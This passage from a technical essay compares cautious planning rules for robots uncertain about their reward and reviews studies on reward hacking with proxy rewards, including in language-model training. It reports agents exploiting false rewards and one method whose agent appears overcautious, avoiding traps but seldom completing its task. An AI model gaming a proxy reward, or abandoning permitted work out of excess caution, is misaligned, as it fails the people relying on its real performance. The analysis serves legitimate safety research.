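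A sizeable minority of students still avoided the coin, and timing can't explain this because the toss came after the draw. But choosing white instead of the coin lowered their chance of winning $10 by only one percentage point, worth ten cents on average, so they had little reason to think hard.

Kuzmics and colleagues also summarize two related studies. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets found in 2016 that few subjects chose Raiffa's hedge and more chose a worse option. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li got a result more favourable to Raiffa. About 50% of their subjects made the ambiguity-averse choice without randomization, compared with 25% to 29% when the payment method included it. In both studies, the order of the coin toss and the state did not affect people's choices.

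Calford (2020) reports in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents* that data from earlier experiments on games don't fit δ = 1, the strongest preference for randomizing that Saito's model allows. A designer who assumes that users will see a coin toss as full protection therefore assumes more than most of these subjects showed.

### One trip, many trips and many robots

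The expected return means more when the robot makes many trips and tosses a new coin for each. The table gives the probability that its average return per trip is below 3, the return from waiting:

| Number of trips | If H1 is true | If H2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | About 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

Over 100 trips, the average return is almost certain to be close to 4.44, whichever reward is true. In this case the third step of the argument is nearly correct, and the robot is protected, in the ordinary sense of the word, against the wrong reward.

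Discounting limits this effect, because a few early trips make up most of the total. The averaging also requires the series to continue after an early failure. Suppose the owner switches the robot off for good after its first worthless trip. With a fresh toss each time, the chance of completing ten trips is 0.03% if H1 is true and 0.3% if H2 is true. If the robot tosses once and keeps to the result, the chances are 44% and 56%. BROIL's linear program can't represent this owner, because it assumes that what happens next doesn't depend on which candidate is true.

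When a robot makes a single irreversible choice, no later trips can make up for a bad toss. Running many copies of the robot doesn't help if they all use the same toss, which can happen when a developer samples one plan and installs it everywhere, or gives every copy the same random seed. If H1 is true, 1,000 such robots together earn either 10,000 or nothing. With separate tosses, they earn about 4,444 on average, with a standard deviation of 157.

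Even separate tosses protect only someone who receives the whole fleet's proceeds, such as a company that owns all the robots. If each robot works for a different household and H1 is true, about 556 of the 1,000 households get nothing unless the households share the proceeds.

A designer may have another reason to randomize when writing one rule for many robots. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, so everyone does badly if everyone makes the same choice. Having each person toss a weighted coin is a simple rule that treats everyone alike. The same rule would suit a fleet whose robots would block each other on a single route. The benefit comes from spreading the robots out, so it would remain even if the designer knew the true reward.

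### Choosing between the two criteria

Averaging over the coin toss before taking the worst case suits a delivery company that cares about total reward and whose robots make thousands of small, separate trips, each with a fresh toss. It also suits a single choice if the people affected have set the reward scale through their own choices between lotteries and are willing to be judged by their chances instead of their results. In both cases the robot should take A with probability 4/9, and the engineer should make sure it doesn't replan just because it has seen how the coin landed.

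For a single irreversible action, or a fleet that shares one toss, averaging after taking the worst case is better if the aim is to limit the harm that actually occurs. The robot then waits and gets a certain 3. Restricting the planner to deterministic policies gives the same result, but makes larger problems harder to solve because an ordinary linear program is no longer enough. It also gives up an expected return of 1.44 under each candidate reward. If there is no safe option like waiting, every choice may have the same bad worst case, and the rule then gives no guidance. A coin toss still keeps the chance of the bad result below certainty under each candidate, so it has some value in that case even for a single choice.

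## How the rules compare in caution

Economists judge which of two agents is more cautious by looking at their choices between an uncertain option and a sure one. Comparing how often two robots wait isn't enough, because one may wait more often simply when waiting is the better option.

### A definition of "more cautious"

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, call one person more ambiguity-averse than another if two things hold for every sure option x and uncertain option f:

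- If the second person finds x at least as good as f, so does the first.
- If the second person strictly prefers x to f, so does the first.

Of two people, the more averse one accepts an uncertain option over a sure one only when the other does too. In reward learning, a sure option has the same return under every candidate reward, as waiting does in the running example.

The comparison also requires both people to value outcomes the same way. Ghirardato and Marinacci give the example of two people who bet on an urn of black and red balls. Both think each colour has probability 1/2, but one values money at face value and the other by its square root. The second turns down more bets only because they dislike risk, since neither cares that the urn's contents are unknown. Similarly, we can compare two planning rules only if they use the same returns, with the same zero point and scale for each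 candidate.

The mean, BROIL, CVaR, the minimum and the exponential rule all give a sure return of x a score of x. For such rules, the definition makes rule 2 at least as cautious as rule 1 exactly when rule 2 never gives a policy a higher score than rule 1 does. Suppose first that rule 2's scores are never higher. If rule 1 ranks x at least as high as f, then x is at least rule 1's score for f, and so at least rule 2's, which means rule 2 also ranks x at least as high as f. Conversely, suppose rule 2 is at least as cautious, and let x equal rule 1's score for f. Rule 1 ranks x and f equally, so rule 2 must rank x at least as high as f, which means its score for f is no higher than x.

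For rules that take the lowest average over a set of beliefs, a larger set means more caution, because adding beliefs can only lower the minimum. Suppose one rule's set includes a belief q that a second rule's set leaves out. Then some list of returns has a lower average under q than under any belief in the second set. The first rule gives that list a lower score, so the second rule isn't more cautious. Ghirardato and Marinacci find that, under maxmin expected utility, one rule is at least as cautious as another exactly when its set contains the other's.

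### From the mean to the per-step minimum

Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of candidate i, and qᵢ its probability under an allowed belief. The main rules allow these beliefs:

- Mean reward: only qᵢ = pᵢ.
- BROIL: any q with λpᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) pᵢ.
- CVaR alone: any q with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1 − α).
- Minimum over the sampled rewards: any q at all over those rewards.
- Per-step minimum: any q, chosen afresh at each step.

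With the same sample and α, each set contains the one before it, so the list runs from least to most cautious. For the per-step minimum, a sure option has to give the same reward at every step under every candidate reward function.

The order can fail when the settings differ. For route A, BROIL at λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95 gives a score of 3, while CVaR alone at α = 0.5 gives 2. For the earlier lava crossing, a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001, BROIL gives −10.5 and CVaR gives −2. Neither setting is more cautious overall, because BROIL allows larger increases in small probabilities, while CVaR allows a candidate's probability to fall to zero.

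The exponential rule is more cautious than the mean and less cautious than the minimum over every possible candidate, and it becomes more cautious as τ falls. It can be more or less cautious than BROIL or CVaR, depending on the case. With τ = 5, it scores route A at 3.7, above BROIL's 3, but it scores the same lava crossing at about −965.

Minimax regret can be less cautious than maximizing the average return. Suppose the only choices are an uncertain option and a sure return of x. The largest regret from the uncertain option is x minus its lowest return, and the largest regret from the sure one is the uncertain option's highest return minus x. A robot using minimax regret therefore takes the uncertain option whenever x is below the midpoint of that option's lowest and highest returns. For route B the midpoint is 4, so the robot prefers B to a sure 3.5. A robot that maximizes the average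 return takes the sure 3.5, because B averages 3.2. How cautious minimax regret appears also depends on which other options are available, as the choice between route A and waiting did earlier.

The table shows what each rule does in the running example if the robot can randomize.

| Rule | Policy | Average return | Lower of the two expected returns | Lowest return on one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
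| Mean reward | Always A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| BROIL, λ = 0.8, α = 0.5 | Always A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| BROIL, λ = 0.5, α = 0.95 | A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CVaR alone, α = 0.95 | A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Minimum, both candidates sampled | A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Per-step minimum, taken for each action | Always wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |
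| Exponential rule, τ = 5 | A with probability 0.62, otherwise B | 4.93 | 3.05 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | A with probability 5/9, otherwise B | 4.76 | 3.56 | 0 |

Three rules in the middle of the order give the same policy here, because both candidates have probabilities far above the tail share of 0.05. Without the coin, the mean and the exponential rule lead to route A, while CVaR, the minimum and minimax regret lead to waiting. BROIL's cautious setting gives route A and waiting the same score.

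### The effect of sample size

The minimum's place in the order also depends on how many rewards the planner samples. Suppose a route's return has a normal distribution over the posterior. The lowest of N independent samples is above a level m with probability (1 − Φ(m))^N, where Φ(m) is the probability that a single sample falls below m. Setting this to one half gives

Φ(m) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N), or roughly 0.69/N.

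The lowest of 10 samples typically falls near the 7th percentile of the distribution, the lowest of 100 near the 0.7th, and the lowest of 1,000 near the 0.07th. A designer who chooses the number of samples, N, therefore also chooses roughly how far into the lower tail the minimum falls.

The next table gives the average minimum and the average CVaR with a tail share of 0.05, in standard deviations from the mean. The last two columns apply them to a route with a mean return of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

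| Samples | Minimum | CVaR | Route's score by the minimum | Route's score by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.54 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −2.02 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −2.06 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

If waiting is worth 3, a robot that uses the minimum typically takes this route with 10 samples but waits with 100 or 1,000, even though the route and the evidence are the same. A robot that uses CVaR typically takes the route in all three cases. With 10 samples, CVaR equals the minimum because the worst 5% is only half of one sample.

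As samples are added, the CVaR estimate approaches a fixed value, the CVaR of the whole posterior, which is −2.06 here. Brown and colleagues describe their calculation as a sample average approximation, a standard method in stochastic programming whose errors for finite samples are well understood. The sample minimum does not approach a fixed value when the distribution has no lower limit. If the rewards are bounded, for instance because every weight vector has length 1, the minimum does approach a limit, but that limit is determined by the bound rather than the probabilities.

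A planner that takes the minimum over a small sample can also be less cautious than one that uses CVaR on the full posterior. For a normal distribution, this happens on average with fewer than about 32 samples.

### The pot of gold and the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Suppose an unfamiliar patch of ground is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1, and walking past it is worth 0. The patch scores −1 under both the minimum and CVaR with a tail share of 0.05, so the robot gives up an average gain of 49.5 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Under BROIL at λ = 0.5 the patch scores 24.25, so the robot investigates. If the bad case had a probability of only 0.01, the CVaR score would be 79.8, and only a planner using the minimum would still stay away.

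Brown and colleagues make a similar case against treating the reward as if an opponent had chosen it. A robot that plans this way will never cross a new patch of red flooring, because the patch could be lava. The usual reply is that avoiding a rare catastrophe justifies the lost opportunities, which is why they would have a driverless car treat an unfamiliar object as a hazard.

High stakes alone don't justify a rule more cautious than the mean, though. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses L with probability 0.01. A planner that maximizes the mean takes it only if L is below 99. Under this rule, a vacuum cleaner that could lose 5 would take the shortcut, but a car that could lose 10,000 would not. BROIL at λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95 weights the loss as if its probability were 0.105, so it takes the shortcut only if L is below about 8.5. A planner that maximizes the minimum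 never takes it.

The mean and BROIL therefore lead to different choices when L is between 8.5 and 99. At L = 50, refusing the short cut lowers the average reward per trip by 0.49 if the true probability is 0.01, but raises it by 4.1 if the true probability is 0.1. The catastrophe argument supports BROIL here only if the designer has reason to think the posterior understates the danger, so it depends on the quality of the posterior and not on the stakes. Such an understatement is often plausible, since small posterior probabilities are hard to estimate and fixing the length of the weight vector limits how large L can be.

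A robot that always walks past the patch also learns nothing about it, so it gives up the same gain on every trip and its losses add up.

### Asking the designer

By asking about the true reward, a planner can replace this permanent avoidance with a single delay. In the running example, learning the true reward before setting off raises the average return from 6 to 9.2, so a planner that maximizes the average should ask if it has to give up less than 3.2 to do so. A worst-case planner's guaranteed return rises from 4.44 to 8, so asking is worth up to 3.56, or up to 5 if the planner can't randomize.

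If the designer's answer can be wrong, however, a worst-case planner may fail to use it. Suppose the designer names the right candidate with probability 0.9. A robot that commits in advance to whichever route suits the answer has an expected return of 9 under H1 and 7.2 under H2, both well above 4.44. But if the robot plans again after hearing the answer, both candidates are still possible. The minimum doesn't depend on how probable each candidate is, so the robot goes back to the 4/9 mixture even though one candidate is now improbable.

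With BROIL at the cautious setting, the robot always takes route A if the designer names H1, which raises H1's posterior probability to 0.93. If the designer names H2, H2's probability rises to only 0.86, and the robot still mixes routes. A planner that maximizes average reward follows the answer in both cases and earns 8.28 on average.

Asking questions works better for the vacuum cleaner than for the car, which has to brake or change lanes before anyone could reply. A cautious default is still useful while the robot waits for an answer, or if the designer doesn't know it. A robot also asks only about possibilities that are still uncertain under its posterior.

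### Planning for every reward that correlates with the proxy

Two studies from 2026 tested cautious rules against reward hacking in learned policies. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a proxy reward and a reference policy, which supplies familiar behaviour. They assume the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and they plan for the worst reward with that correlation.

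They rescale every reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let m be a new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far its occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. Its worst-case return is then

r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²).

Geometrically, the change in behaviour has a part of size m that the proxy accounts for and a remainder of size √(χ² − m²). The opponent has to give the proxy a weight of r, but can aim the remaining weight, √(1 − r²), directly against that remainder.

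In the running example, suppose the reference policy picks each option with probability 1/3 and the proxy is H1. If the robot always takes route A, m is 1.35 and χ² is 2, so the worst-case return is positive only if r is above 0.29. Below that, the robot does better by keeping the reference policy, which scores 0 whatever r is.

Liu and colleagues trained policies with this max-min objective on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task. In traffic control, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward uses commuting time. In pandemic policy, the proxy leaves out political costs. The other tasks are blood-glucose control, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but gets a false bonus at a sprinkler, and language-model training. For language-model training, the proxy reward comes from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion.

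The main baseline was ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². Both methods estimate χ² with a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. ORPO* is ORPO with more training for that network. The table gives average true returns in each task's own units and worst-case returns on the rescaled measure.

| Task | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: ORPO* | True: max-min | Worst: ORPO | Worst: ORPO* | Worst: max-min |
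|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

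The max-min policy had the best worst-case return in every task except tomatoes. In the pandemic task it also avoided reward hacking, whereas ORPO ended up with a lower true return than the reference policy. But ORPO had the higher true return in traffic, tomatoes and language-model training. That comparison is biased towards ORPO, because its developers tuned its penalty using the true return, which a designer can't observe in practice. An ensemble of reward models, tested only on the language model, reached 16.12.

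Max-min trains directly on worst-case return, so its large improvements on that measure are less impressive than they look. The reference policy scores 0 in the worst case, so an exact solution would score at least 0. Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so training stopped well short of the best cautious policy.

In another test, which is fairer to the alternatives, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels for traffic and the pandemic, then scored the finished policies on all of them. The max-min policies had high average returns and low variance over a wide range of correlations.

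Results depended heavily on the r used in training. Among values from 0.1 to 0.9, the max-min policy's true return beat the reference policy's only at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic, from 0.2 to 0.6 in tomatoes, and from 0.7 upwards in the pandemic and glucose tasks. At r = 0.1 in traffic, the max-min policy's return was −1,428, far below the reference policy's −1,004. Poor optimization probably contributed to the poor results at low r, which Liu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. A very cautious agent would copy the reference policy and match its return, so caution alone can't explain a lower return.

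They suggest two ways to handle an unknown correlation r. A designer could obtain true rewards for a sample of states and actions, compute a confidence interval for r, and plan with its lower bound. Alternatively, an agent could apply minimax regret over the possible values of r, though they have not tested this.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* shrinks an action's estimated value where the estimate looks unreliable. Let μ be the average value from five separately initialized estimators, σ_m the spread among them, and σ_h the spread among three simulated human annotators. The action's score is

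μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

with λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5 in the main tests. (These symbols have nothing to do with BROIL's λ and α or a demonstrator's β.) An action worth 4 with σ_m = 0 and σ_h = 1 therefore scores 2.

This rule falls outside the order above because it is cautious only about positive values. An action worth −10 with the same uncertainty scores −5, so the agent prefers it to a sure −6. Adding a constant to every value can reverse the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

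The main experiment used grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that pay 4 in the observed reward but are bad under the true one. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, over the last 100 of 500 training episodes and averaged over ten seeds, the results were:

| Method | Trap visits | Mean observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (standard deep Q-learning) | 4,289.5 | 165.87 |
| CQL (lowers the values of unfamiliar actions) | 4,366.6 | 169.03 |
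| CPO (adds safety constraints) | 4,301.1 | 166.35 |
| TRPO (limits each policy update) | 4,359.0 | 168.72 |
| Uncertainty discounting | 274.0 | 1.23 |

Trap visits fell by 93.6% compared with DQN. Another table in the same paper lists 10 visits, against 141 for the baseline, on a grid of the same size. The paper does not explain why the two tables differ.

The paper presents the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided the traps. But each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the shortest path to the goal takes 18 steps, so an agent that went straight there would earn about 8.2. A mean of 1.23 suggests the agent seldom reached the goal. On the 6-by-6 grid its true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. These results look like overcaution, since the agent stopped exploiting the false reward but also seems to have stopped doing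 its task.

The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to recognize. One annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, which almost guaranteed high disagreement at traps. On the 6-by-6 grid, ordinary Q-learning made 16.2 trap visits. Discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone reduced this to 4, and discounting by both kinds of uncertainty reduced it to about zero. Measuring both without discounting left 13.5 visits, so the estimates helped only when they changed the agent's choices.

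The paper reports similar patterns on two simulated walking robots. On Walker2d, the standard methods PPO and SAC reached returns of about 350, which the paper attributes to exploiting the physics simulator. The discounting agent stayed near 110, about the same as a policy trained separately with a penalty for jerky movement. When the simulated feedback had 30% noise, mean safety violations were 0.4 with discounting and 23.4 without. Values of λ above 10 reduced exploration and lowered returns. The paper also proposes that an agent abstain and defer the decision when its uncertainty passes a threshold, so that it would sometimes ask instead of avoiding.

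### Errors that no rule corrects

Every rule in this comparison starts from a set of candidate rewards and protects only against the rewards in that set. Suppose the true reward in the running example is a third function that nobody considered, under which both routes return −50 and waiting returns 0. The 4/9 mixture guarantees 4.44 under H1 and H2 but returns −50 under the third function. Waiting would have been safe only by luck, since it could have a disastrous return under a different omitted reward.

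Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a version of their method that considers only weighted sums of the proxy's features. Under the worst reward of that kind, its policy scored 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the worst reward could be built from the true reward's features instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The general max-min method, which doesn't assume a list of features, lost little or nothing.

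A posterior can also include the true reward but give it far too little probability. If H2 deserves a probability of 0.4 and the posterior gives it 0.0001, BROIL's cautious setting raises this to about 0.001 and CVaR with a tail share of 0.05 raises it to 0.002. The robot takes route A under either rule. A planner that samples 1,000 rewards has less than a 10% chance of drawing H2. If the posterior gives H2 a probability of exactly zero, reweighting leaves it at zero and sampling never draws it. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it is robust only to the uncertainty the agent has represented.

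Finally, the features may not distinguish new things from familiar ones. If a camera system gives lava the same features as dirt, every candidate reward assigns the two the same value. The candidates then agree about crossing lava, so the robot has no reason to be cautious or to ask. The max-min method has a related problem, because its protection in unfamiliar states depends on a network that recognizes them. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, that network classified every state the policies reached as familiar, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events.
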